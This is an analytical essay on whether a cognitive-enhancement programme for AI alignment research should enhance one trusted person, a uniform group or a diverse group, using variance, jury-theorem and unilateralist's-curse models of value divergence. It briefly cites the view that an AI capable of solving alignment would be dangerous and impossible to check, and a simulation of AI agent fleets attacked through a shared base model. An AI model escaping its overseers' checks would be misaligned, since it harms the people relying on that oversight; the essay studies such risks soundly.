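# Choosing People for Cognitive Enhancement: Diverse Groups, Uniform Groups and Copies of One Person

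## The choice between one trusted person and many different people

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's ability to think far above its present level, through genetics, medicine, neural interfaces or brain emulation. Nobody has done this yet. A few writers, most of them worried about advanced AI, want people to try because they believe some problems of the coming decades are too hard for even the smartest people alive today. Any such programme would have to decide whether to enhance one person its sponsors trust or many people, who might be similar to or very different from one another. The choice matters because enhancement may change what a person wants as well as how well she reasons, and other people would find it hard to correct someone who reasons far better than they do.

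### What enhancement would take, and what exists in 2026

The most detailed advocate is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whom Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* identifies as a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which he wrote in 2024 under the name tsvibt, he set a target of many people about seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. IQ tests use a standard deviation of 15 points, so that would be 105 points above average. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion stands that high, so probably none of the eight billion people now alive do. No test measures ability at that level, and the number is best read as a degree of rarity. He also uses a looser standard in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA means human intelligence amplification), where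 in January 2026 he described strong enhancement as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points.

Embryo selection, the only method on sale, falls far short of either figure. When a couple produces several embryos through IVF, a company can compute a polygenic score for each, which is a weighted sum over thousands of genetic variants that each shift the predicted trait a little. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Herasight screens for IQ among other things, according to Stein (2026), *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. Nucleus Genomics made a bolder claim in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's white paper gives an expected gap of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos, so choosing the best instead of an average one would gain about 7.

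That figure follows from Nucleus's statement that its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. Siblings differ with about half the genetic variance of the whole population, so the predicted scores of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of roughly 15 × √(0.19/2), or 4.6 points. The highest of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of 4.6 × 1.54, or about 7 points. The 19% is disputed. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell*, which Freedom Bunker cites, put the gain from ten embryos at about 3 points. The advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately pick out the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) called polygenic screening unproven and advised against any clinical use for now,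 and its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), rejects selection for nonmedical traits.

Even if Nucleus is right that choosing the best of ten embryos gains 7 points, that is a fifteenth of Benson-Tilsen's target, and better genetic scores would not close the gap. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, estimated from 2016–2017 data that selecting the best of ten on common genetic variants could gain at most about 9 points. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would raise Nucleus's 7 points only to 11 or 12.

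Going further than embryo selection means changing the genome itself. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the startup Origin Genomics was testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, with the stated aim of targeting inherited disease, and that US law forbids making a baby from an edited embryo. Raising intelligence would also take a great many edits at once, because each variant has such a small effect. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says such editing may be "quite a few years away". Benson-Tilsen still thinks germline engineering, which changes the genome a child starts life with, is the route that will work. The main obstacle he names is epigenetic. A cell needs the right chemical state for its genes to switch on and off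 properly during development, and biologists do not know how to give an engineered cell that state.

Methods for adults looked weaker in his 2024 survey, and the numbers here date from then. Editing an adult's brain cells is limited by problems with delivery and DNA damage, and it comes after the years in which many of the relevant genes act. His optimistic estimate of the maximum gain was two or three standard deviations. Neural interfaces, which connect electrodes to brain tissue, offered fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guessed that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. The electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded. The last method is emulation, software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would, but no human emulation exists.

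### Why some people want it for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent AI built by present methods to kill everyone. They argue for cognitive enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers, like alchemists trying to make gold, cannot tell a real solution from an idea that merely feels like one. In most sciences, a failed experiment exposes the error and researchers can try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failed attempt at superintelligence to leave nobody to learn from it. They also oppose handing the problem to AI, because they think an AI clever enough to solve it would be clever enough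 to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they are rationalising and stop expecting success where there is none.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a slow plan in which governments first shut down frontier AI development and a large number of enhanced researchers then work for years or decades. They present enhancement as the most promising of several things to try, while Benson-Tilsen calls it the only way forward. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of their supplement, suggests that if alignment stays out of reach, smarter people could still design better treaties and institutions.

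They trust such people because humans come "pre-aligned". A smarter human would still have the brain architecture and emotions of other humans, and the smartest people alive share everyone else's basic social motives. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that ordinary problems remain. People who act on behalf of others may serve themselves, the stakes are much higher when the task is to build a superintelligence, and they consider a grab for power a reasonable worry. They expect these problems to be tractable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

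The first two conditions are hard to meet with the method Benson-Tilsen thinks most likely to succeed, because it works on embryos. Adult volunteers have records that others can examine, and doctors could in principle raise their abilities in stages and stop if something looked wrong. An embryo has no record, and a programme that chooses parents and genomes must wait about twenty years to find out what sort of people it has helped to make. Editing adults would avoid this problem only if it could raise their abilities by three standard deviations, the optimistic ceiling, and the volunteers were already four above the mean, a level that about one person in thirty thousand reaches in a normal distribution.

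### Value divergence

Value divergence is a change after enhancement that leaves a person pursuing aims that the people who chose them would reject. The choosers may be wrong, so the term covers both a researcher whom a faulty treatment has made indifferent to other people and one who has thought harder than her sponsors and reached a better aim that they would refuse. The sponsors might be unable to tell these two cases apart. The term does not cover someone who had bad aims all along and hid them. Better vetting could have caught that person, but no vetting can rule out a change that comes later.

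Sceptics of the "pre-aligned" argument point out that ordinary humans share many motives but still cheat, dominate and kill one another. They argue that most people behave tolerably partly because nobody is much more powerful than everybody else. Benson-Tilsen favours enhancement but makes a related point in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Societies usually rely on a strong moral majority to restrain people who deviate from it. When only a few people have access to a technology that empowers its users, a deviating minority might capture it, or the few who have it might themselves start "morally deviating".

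Enhancement may also improve some traits without improving others. Benson-Tilsen expects programmes to raise IQ because it is easy to measure, and he leaves kindness, emotional regulation and conscientiousness outside his definition of intelligence. He compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. He thinks emulation carries the greatest risk of altered values of the methods he surveys, because the brain structures that most affect what a person wants are among the hardest to model accurately.

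Defenders can fairly reply that cleverer people do not seem to be crueller on the whole, and that Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim only for modest enhancement. But this enhancement may not be so modest. Six standard deviations already corresponds to one person in a billion, so one or two steps beyond von Neumann may not be far from Benson-Tilsen's seven. The clever people on whom the reply rests also got their abilities through ordinary birth and grew up among rough equals. They are decent evidence that high intelligence is compatible with good aims, but much weaker evidence about a person whom a new treatment has changed or who has no equals left.

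### Four ways to choose, and three ways to differ

Sponsors who take value divergence seriously could still choose in very different ways:

- They could enhance one person, the one they trust most. Everything then depends on their judgement of her and on her staying recognisably the same.
- They could enhance a uniform group, many people who resemble that person. If the members are so alike that what makes one fail tends to make all fail, the group is a monoculture.
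- They could enhance a diverse group, or diverse cohort, whose members differ in values, background or way of thinking.
- They could emulate one trusted researcher and run many copies, which would give them a large workforce of minds that all begin as the same person.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a team in mind, and Benson-Tilsen wants many people and assumes open access to the technology, so neither proposal relies on one person. Neither specifies how much the members should differ, though the demand for visible altruism somewhat favours a group that shares at least one value.

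"Diverse" can mean several things here. People can differ in their values, meaning what they want and what they would give up to get it. They can differ in background, such as country, class, religion, profession or upbringing. They can also differ in how they think, meaning the methods they use, the evidence they notice and the mistakes they tend to make. People from different backgrounds may still have similar values and ways of thinking.

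A team might have three researchers from Lagos, Osaka and Lima who had the same doctoral supervisor. All three approach every question by building a formal model, and all think the right goal is the greatest total welfare of everyone who will ever live. On most questions they would reach the same answer by the same steps, even though they look like a varied team. Twin sisters from one small town might then replace two of them. One is a physicist who builds models and wants the greatest total welfare. The other is a trial lawyer who starts by looking for the hostile reading of any claim, and who thinks a good future is one in which existing nations and faiths survive. The sisters have almost the same background, but they want different things and would catch different errors.

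A recruiter can learn an applicant's background from a form, and tests can reveal something about how the applicant thinks. Values are the hardest to judge, because they show mainly in conduct over many years and applicants have a strong incentive to describe them in whatever way will get them chosen.

### Two claims about variety

On one view, the sponsors do better to back several different people because they cannot know in advance whose values will change. Whatever changes one person's values is less likely to change the others', and those who have not changed can notice and resist the one who has. Benson-Tilsen comes close to this view when he warns that a large early cohort of enhanced people might form a cohesive community, whose members would then tend to make the same mistakes together. A united group would also do less to check its members' flaws.

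The opposing view is that a more varied group is more likely to split into factions. Each extra person might diverge, and if one very capable person can do great harm alone, a larger group offers more chances for it to happen. Differences in values add to the danger, because people who want different futures have a reason to fight once they are powerful enough to bring those futures about. Those who share an aim may band together against the others, and each side may feel it has to act first. One trusted person has no rival of this kind, and a group whose members all want the same thing has less to fight about. Benson-Tilsen also lists conflict among the dangers of enhancement, but he describes conflicts in society at large, between countries or between supporters and opponents of the technology, and does not discuss rival camps among the enhanced.

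## When spreading enhancement over several people reduces risk

Both claims about variety can be true, depending on the group's decision rule, meaning how members' choices combine into an outcome. Adding people reduces risk if the group decides jointly, because the others can outvote a member who has changed or dilute her influence, but it increases risk if any member can do the damage alone. The size of the effect depends on correlation, meaning how strongly one member's divergence is linked to another's, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Nobody can yet measure this correlation or the risk of divergence, so the probabilities below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

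### When the group acts on its average

Some decisions are matters of degree, such as how much of a budget to spend on safety tests. Suppose a group of enhanced researchers makes such decisions by averaging its members' answers, and that enhancement shifts each member's answer away from the one her sponsors would want. Assume that every member's shift has the same variance σ² (the average squared difference between the shift and its expected value) and that any two members' shifts have correlation ρ.

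Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, used the formula this problem needs to study the risk of a set of investments. To get the variance of a weighted sum, one takes every pair of items, multiplies their two weights by their covariance, and adds up the results. The covariance of two items is their correlation times their two standard deviations. Each item also pairs with itself, which contributes its own variance. In an average of n people every weight is 1/n, so there are n self-pairs worth σ²/n² each and n(n − 1) pairs of different people worth ρσ²/n² each. The total is

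σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding people shrinks (1 − ρ)/n towards zero but doesn't change the correlation, ρ. With a correlation of 0.3 and ten people, 0.3 + 0.07, or 37%, of one person's variance remains. Since n independent people would leave 1/n of it, these ten reduce variance as much as 1/0.37, or 2.7, independent people would. This is the group's effective number. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) and can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3, however large the group.

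| Correlation | 3 people | 10 people | 100 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a group of ten with a correlation of 0.3, lowering the correlation to 0.1 nearly doubles the effective number, while adding ninety more people of the same kind raises it by about a fifth. Markowitz made the same point about shares. A portfolio of sixty railway companies is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. A uniform group of enhanced people would have the same weakness. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he called the limit that correlation places on diversification the "law of the average covariance".

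Spreading enhancement over several people also doesn't reduce a shift that every member shares. If the treatment reliably makes people a little more ruthless, the group's average becomes more ruthless by the same amount, whatever the group's size. The variance above leaves this change out because it measures only scatter around the expected shift, whereas sponsors care about distance from their own aims. If μ is the expected shift, the average squared distance from those aims is μ² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], and only the (1 − ρ)/n term falls as n grows. If μ is as large as σ, one person gives 2σ² and ten people at a correlation of 0.3 give 1.37σ². The group therefore reduces the average squared distance by less than a third, although it reduces the variance by 63%. The ten would agree with one another fairly well, and an observer could easily mistake that agreement for a sign that nothing had gone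 wrong.

The case for enhancing a group also depends on large shifts being disproportionately bad. That seems a reasonable assumption here, since a small shift might waste some money while a large one might lead to something irreversible. But if harm grows only in proportion to how far the group's average moves in a bad direction, averaging over several people does not lower the expected harm, and the sponsors should enhance whoever has the lowest expected shift. Markowitz opened his argument with a similar point about investing. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of the expected returns of its parts, so an investor who cares only about expected return should put all her money into the share where it is highest.

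Averaging can help even when the members are not equally reliable. At a correlation of 0.3, the plain average of two people has a lower variance than the steadier one alone if the other's standard deviation is less than about 1.46 times as large. Above that ratio, the sponsors would have to give the less steady person a smaller weight or leave her out. Markowitz also allowed that one holding might be so much better than all the others, in both return and variance, that it is best to own only that one. Advocates of a single trusted person must think they have found someone like this and can recognise her before the treatment.

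A shared cause, something that acts on every member at once, can reduce the protection a large group offers against risk. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated a firm whose AI agents handle customer operations and sometimes cause losses when attacked. They calculated the financial buffer per agent needed to cover recoverable losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the buffer fell to $153 each, not far above the expected loss of $59. In a fleet of 256 agents built on one base model, where a common factor tended to hit many at the same time, it fell only to $782.

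Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the shared-model fleet gets "essentially no diversification credit". This overstates their result, because $782 is still only about a third of what one agent needs, though the fleet does lose most of the remaining gain. They call all their parameters illustrative, so the figures show how a shared cause works but don't estimate how large its effect is in real AI systems, let alone among people. The comparison also covers only recoverable losses that a firm can pool. They argue that only prevention, not a buffer, works for irreversible harm.

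### When a majority decides

Committees often settle yes-or-no choices by vote. The best-known result about voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives its modern form. The theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking it, and that the voters are independent. Among groups with an odd number of voters, the majority is then more likely to be right in larger groups, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as group size increases.

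The last part follows from the law of large numbers. In a large group, the share of correct votes settles near the probability that each voter is correct. If that probability is 60%, about 60% of the votes will be correct, which is a majority. The majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five such voters and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

By the same argument, adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the share of correct votes settles near 40% as the group grows, so the majority is right 32% of the time with five voters and only about 2% of the time with 101.

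When the jury theorem is applied to enhancement, a "correct" voter is a member whose aims the sponsors would still accept. If each member has less than an even chance of diverging, a larger voting group makes a diverged majority less likely. If each member is more likely than not to diverge, a larger group makes a diverged majority more likely, and one person is the safer choice. At a 60% chance of divergence, a group of five has a diverged majority 68% of the time. There is no evidence that divergence would be rare in people seven standard deviations above the mean, though people who discuss it usually treat it as a rare accident. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that, before there is evidence about how competent independent voters are, the conditions that make a large group's majority almost certain to be correct are very unlikely to hold, unless the rules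 give better reasoners more weight.

The other weak point is the assumption that members judge independently. Secret ballots and separate offices stop members from influencing one another, but they do not make the members independent. *Jury Theorems* lists common causes that push votes in the same direction even among people who never meet, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as heat or noise that impair everyone's judgement. For enhanced people, a shared treatment would be another common cause.

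*Odds Law* (2026) proves a theorem that makes the effect exact. It assumes that voters are independent once the causes they share are fixed. As the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the shared causes leave each voter more likely wrong than right. A shared cause that makes voters less accurate therefore only slows the approach to the truth if each voter's chance of being right stays above one half, but if it pushes that chance below one half, it creates a minimum error that adding voters cannot remove.

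The two-option framework is slightly too pessimistic in one respect, because there are many ways to diverge from the sponsors' aims and only roughly one way to stay loyal to them. Three members who diverge for unrelated reasons might want a religious state, a private fortune and the end of all farming, so there may be no harmful proposal that all three would support. A diverged majority is therefore more dangerous when its members diverged for the same reason, since they are then more likely to share a new aim. Even a diverged majority with no shared aim can do harm by voting down proposals that the sponsors would want.

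### When one member can act alone

A vote gives no protection if a member can go ahead without it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied this situation for people who all want the common good. In their model, each of N people can carry out an initiative, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates its value with random error. If the initiative is harmful and each person independently has probability p of judging it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

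The chance that someone wrongly goes ahead grows quickly with the number of agents who can act alone. Suppose that the true value is −1, that each agent acts if their own estimate is positive, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five, even though none of them is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues describe this unilateralist's curse as the reverse side of Condorcet's theorem. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further above it.

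A group can do harm through one member's honest mistake even if nobody's values have changed. Where anyone can act alone, this risk is greater in a diverse group than in a uniform one, because people who think differently make more independent errors, so it is more likely that somebody will get the answer badly wrong. Independent errors are an advantage when the group decides by vote.

Bostrom and colleagues give several real cases. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission might produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism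 together and published it. It is debatable whether those two acts were mistakes, but Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859 was more clearly one. Many people there could have released rabbits earlier, but he was the one who did it, with a dozen or two brought from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes that agents who can each act alone should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. Sharing information can help, and so can a stricter personal standard for acting. In one version of the paper's model, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for one agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four, in units of the standard deviation of the agents' errors. Agents can also agree to follow a majority vote, which did nearly as well in the paper's simulations as knowing the true value of the action. American microbiologists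 did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA until a conference could discuss its safety, and they kept to the agreement.

These remedies address error and do little about value divergence. Each depends on members who want the common good and therefore keep to the agreement even when they disagree with the result. A member whose aims have changed lacks that reason to comply. Bostrom and colleagues consider a nation that votes on whether to cool the climate but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, and suggest excluding it from the vote. That might be fair to the others, but it would not stop the project. To stop a member whose values have diverged, the sponsors would need to make the act physically impossible for one person to carry out.

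*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, objects that acts by lone dissenters have done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection matters for an enhancement programme because, if most of the group diverges, a member who can tell outsiders without permission may be the last protection. But it only supports letting any member raise an alarm, not letting any member release a pathogen.

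*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two rules for such cases, in which a community's supply of a good depends on one member's contribution rather than the sum. Under a weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest contribution. In Hirshleifer's example, residents of a round island each build part of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Under a best-shot rule, the supply equals the largest contribution, as when any one person's success wins a prize for the whole community.

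Keeping a secret is a weakest-link task, because one leak exposes it. Kovenock and Roberson treat the targets of terrorism as a weakest-link network, and quote the IRA's statement after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher that she had to be lucky every time and the IRA only once. Solving a research problem is closer to a best-shot task, because everyone can use a single correct proof.

Adding people to a group raises its best contribution and lowers its worst. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems that depend on several people's effort. If effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. Varian also found that in best-shot arrangements, where one person's work is enough for everybody, only the person who gains the most relative to her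 effort does any. Five enhanced researchers who could each notice that a colleague's values had changed might therefore watch less carefully than one researcher assigned to watch.

### Five people with a 10% risk each

To compare the rules, suppose that each of five people independently has a 10% chance of diverging. The chance of a harmful majority, in which at least three diverge, is 0.9%, less than a tenth of the chance that a given person diverges. The chance that at least one of the five diverges is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

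Now suppose that 2 percentage points of each person's 10% risk come from a shared cause, such as an undetected side effect that makes everyone who has the treatment diverge. If the shared cause does not occur, each person diverges independently with probability 8.2%, which keeps her total risk at 10%. The correlation between any two members is then about 0.18. The chance that a majority diverges rises to 2.5%, including 2 points from the shared cause, and the chance that at least one person diverges falls to 36%. If the five are perfectly correlated, they diverge together or not at all, and both chances are 10%.

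Correlation therefore weakens the protection of a vote but also reduces the danger from lone actors, because it concentrates the same amount of divergence in fewer cases. Variety that lowers the correlation reduces risk where harm requires a majority and increases it where one person is enough.

Sponsors may also require approval from two, three or four of the five members. The table covers the worst case, in which diverged members always support harmful acts and always oppose good ones.

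| Votes needed to act | Harmful act passes (independent) | Good act fails (independent) | Harmful act passes (2 points shared) | Good act fails (2 points shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 36% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 2.0% | 36% |

Requiring more votes makes harmful acts less likely, but it also means that fewer diverged members are needed to block good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat blocking as the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, and cite the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. When members can diverge through a shared cause, requiring five votes instead of four barely reduces the chance of a harmful act. The remaining 2% comes from cases where all five have changed together, while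 the chance that diverged members block a good act rises from 7.5% to 36%.

The strength of a shared cause also matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the treatment has a flaw which gives each member an 80% chance of diverging, and that otherwise each has only a 2.2% chance. Each member's overall risk is still 10%, but the risk of a diverged majority among five is now 9.4%. Adding voters raises this figure towards 10%, because a very large group is almost certain to have a diverged majority whenever the flaw is present. Now suppose there is a 25% chance of a milder flaw that raises each member's risk to 30%, with a 3.3% risk otherwise. The overall risk is again 10%, but the five-person majority diverges in only 4.1% of cases. Adding voters lowers this figure towards zero, because most members keep their values even when the flaw is present.

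Members can also influence one another's values. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) extends a standard model of dependent voting in which each of the other members copies an opinion leader's vote with some probability. Suppose one of the five is such a leader, and each of the other four adopts her values with probability one half and otherwise forms their own independently. Each member's risk is still 10%, but the majority now diverges in 7.6% of cases instead of 0.9%. One persuasive member can therefore remove most of the safety of a five-person vote, even if the treatment has no common side effect.

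A majority can be more likely to diverge when members' risks are imperfectly correlated than when all members diverge together. If the members of a group of five diverged only in threes, with the trio chosen at random each time, each could have a 10% risk while a majority diverged in 16.7% of cases. Such an exact pattern is artificial, but at the same individual risk, a cause that affects just enough members to carry a vote is worse for the sponsors than one that affects everyone.

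### One person at 5% or five people at 10%

So far we have assumed that each member of a group is no riskier than a single person would be. In practice, sponsors who need only one person can choose their best candidate and watch her closely, and the fifth-best candidate will probably be less trustworthy. Suppose the choice is between one person with a 5% risk and five people with a 10% risk each.

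If harm requires a majority, the five are less risky than the single person. Their risk is 0.9% if they are independent and 2.5% with the 2-point shared cause, compared with 5% for the single person. They remain less risky until the shared cause accounts for almost 5 of each person's 10 percentage points of risk, a correlation of about 0.46. With perfect correlation, they are twice as risky as the single person.

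If one diverged member is enough to cause harm, five people with a 10% risk each are always riskier than one person with a 5% risk. The chance that at least one of the five diverges can't be lower than one member's own risk, so it is at least 10% however correlated their risks are. If the risks are independent, it is 41%. Five independent people would each need a risk of about 1% to match one person at 5%.

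That comparison leaves out the group's ability to stop a member who diverges. In 80% of the cases where at least one of five independent members diverges, only one does, and four equally able people remain to stop her. A single enhanced person has no equals. If we assume that nobody could stop her, the group matches her 5% risk when loyal colleagues stop about nine in ten harmful attempts. That rate is plausible for a slow scheme, such as diverting money or gathering followers, because colleagues have time to notice. It is not plausible for an act that takes an afternoon and cannot be undone, such as posting the design of a weapon online.

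Sponsors can also enhance colleagues alongside the trusted person. If she has a 5% risk of diverging and two colleagues each have an independent 10% risk, a majority of the three diverges in only 1.9% of cases. The majority is less likely to diverge than she is alone as long as each colleague's risk is below about 19%. But at least one of the three diverges in 23% of cases, so adding colleagues is worthwhile only for decisions that one person cannot carry out alone. *Jury Theorems* describes the same trade-off for committees. Adding a less competent member lowers the average competence, but a larger group can more easily outvote one member's mistake, and either effect can be larger.

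How the risk is spread within the group also matters. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time sometimes reach a wrong majority verdict. If two are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the average is the same but the majority is never wrong. Similarly, five people with a 10% risk each could end up with a diverged majority, but they never would if three had no risk and the other two had 25% each. The chance that at least one person diverges would rise, though, from 41% to 44%. Sponsors with limited time to vet a voting body might therefore do best to make sure that most of its members are reliable. Where anyone can act alone, they should worry about everyone, and most about the least reliable person.

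### Which acts fall under which rule

Averaging fits shared budgets and numerical limits. Majority rule fits decisions that need the group's cooperation, such as approving a large experiment that needs dozens of staff, or adopting a standard that others will follow only if most of the researchers endorse it. In all these cases, enhancing several people is safer than enhancing one if each is more likely than not to keep her values and no single cause strongly affects them all.

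Finding a solution to a hard problem is mostly a best-shot task, meaning that the group fails only if every member fails. So is noticing that a proposed solution is wrong, provided that somebody listens to a lone critic. Variety helps a great deal with such tasks. If five members each have an independent 10% chance of diverging, the chance that all five diverge is one in 100,000, so there is almost always someone left who could warn the sponsors. If 2 points of that 10% come from a shared cause, the chance that all five diverge rises to 2%.

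Spreading enhancement over several people can increase the risk of leaks, sabotage and releases, because one person can copy a file or publish a method alone. Bostrom and colleagues include gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, among the technologies that one party could release on its own. If the programme's work gives each member access to something of this kind, each added person increases the risk, and differences between the members make it more likely that at least one will use it.

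The number of people needed to carry out an act can change. A safe that needs two keys turns a one-person act into a two-person act, which cuts the risk from 41% to 8.1% for the five independent people at 10%. Enhancement can have the opposite effect. One person of far greater ability might be able to do an experiment that takes thirty ordinary scientists, and someone who can persuade or deceive her colleagues may get their votes even if they share none of her aims. A committee could therefore start out working as the majority figures assume, but some years later each member could be able to act without the others.

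## Why different people may still change in the same way

Nobody can yet measure how strongly the members of an enhanced group would tend to change together, but they might do so because they share a treatment, a selection test or an institution, or because the same argument persuades them all. A group can look very varied and still have all four in common, and removing each one requires a different kind of variety.

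### The same treatment

Five people from five countries who take the same drug have much the same risk of side effects. The nearest medical example is a group of Parkinson's drugs called dopamine agonists. They act like dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, and doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

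The DOMINION study (Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 2010) measured how common impulse control disorders are. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers interviewed 3,090 patients picked at random during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada. A manufacturer supported the work. About 17% of the patients on an agonist had at least one disorder, compared with about 7% of the others. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%.

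Surveys of this kind count only people who have a disorder at the time of the survey. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among patients who started without a disorder, it estimated that 51.5% of agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never took an agonist. The second estimate is based on few people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%. Higher doses and longer use were both associated with higher risk, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the drug.

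Doctors chose which patients got an agonist in these studies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Parkinson's disease alone is unlikely to explain the impulse control disorders. The genetic study *Exome Sequencing Reveals Signal Transduction Genes Involved in Impulse Control Disorders* reports that untreated Parkinson's patients have these disorders about as often as healthy people.

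A drug that changes 17% of patients doesn't by itself make their changes correlated. Once we know the drug's effect, knowing that one patient gambles may not help us predict whether the next will. The correlation that matters to sponsors arises because they don't know, before they start, whether their treatment has such an effect. It equals the variance of the risk across the cases they think possible, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average risk. If they think it equally likely that the treatment will change 17% of people or 7%, the correlation is only about 0.02. With the five-year figures of 51.5% and 12.4%, it is about 0.18. A worse side effect would raise it further. In the earlier example of a treatment with a 10% chance of a severe flaw, it is 0.6.

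An early check could also mislead sponsors. In the study by Corvol and colleagues, the share of patients with a disorder rose from 20% at the start to 33% after five years. If five enhanced people each had a 33% chance of having a disorder, the chance that at least three would have one at the same time would be about 20%, compared with 6% at the starting rate.

Choosing people who differ biologically might keep them from all changing in the same way, because most patients on dopamine agonists have no impulse control disorder at any given moment. But nobody can reliably predict which patients will develop one. *Pathways and Genetic Determinants of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Kalinderi, Papaliagkas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 genetic studies, whose results often disagreed and failed to replicate. One study of 52 patients put the odds of a disorder 21 times higher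 with one gene variant, but its margin of error ran from 2 to 231 times. *Dopamine genetic risk score predicts impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (Hall, Weaver and colleagues, 2021) had more success with a score that combined several dopamine genes. Even so, a sponsor who recruits a Brazilian engineer and a Korean historian has no reason to think a drug will act on them differently.

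Using two different treatments is a more reliable way to keep the whole group from changing in the same way. If half the group gets a brain implant and the other half gets gene therapy, a side effect of the implant affects only the first half. But two treatments also give two chances of a bad side effect, which matters if one changed person is enough to cause harm. Sponsors could instead enhance two people first and watch for side effects, but the Parkinson's figures suggest they might have to wait for years.

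Variety in values cannot stop the treatment from working on everyone, but it can make the effects differ. The same drugs lead one patient to gamble and another to overeat. If an enhancement weakened everybody's restraint, people with different desires might pursue different things instead of forming a majority with one harmful aim.

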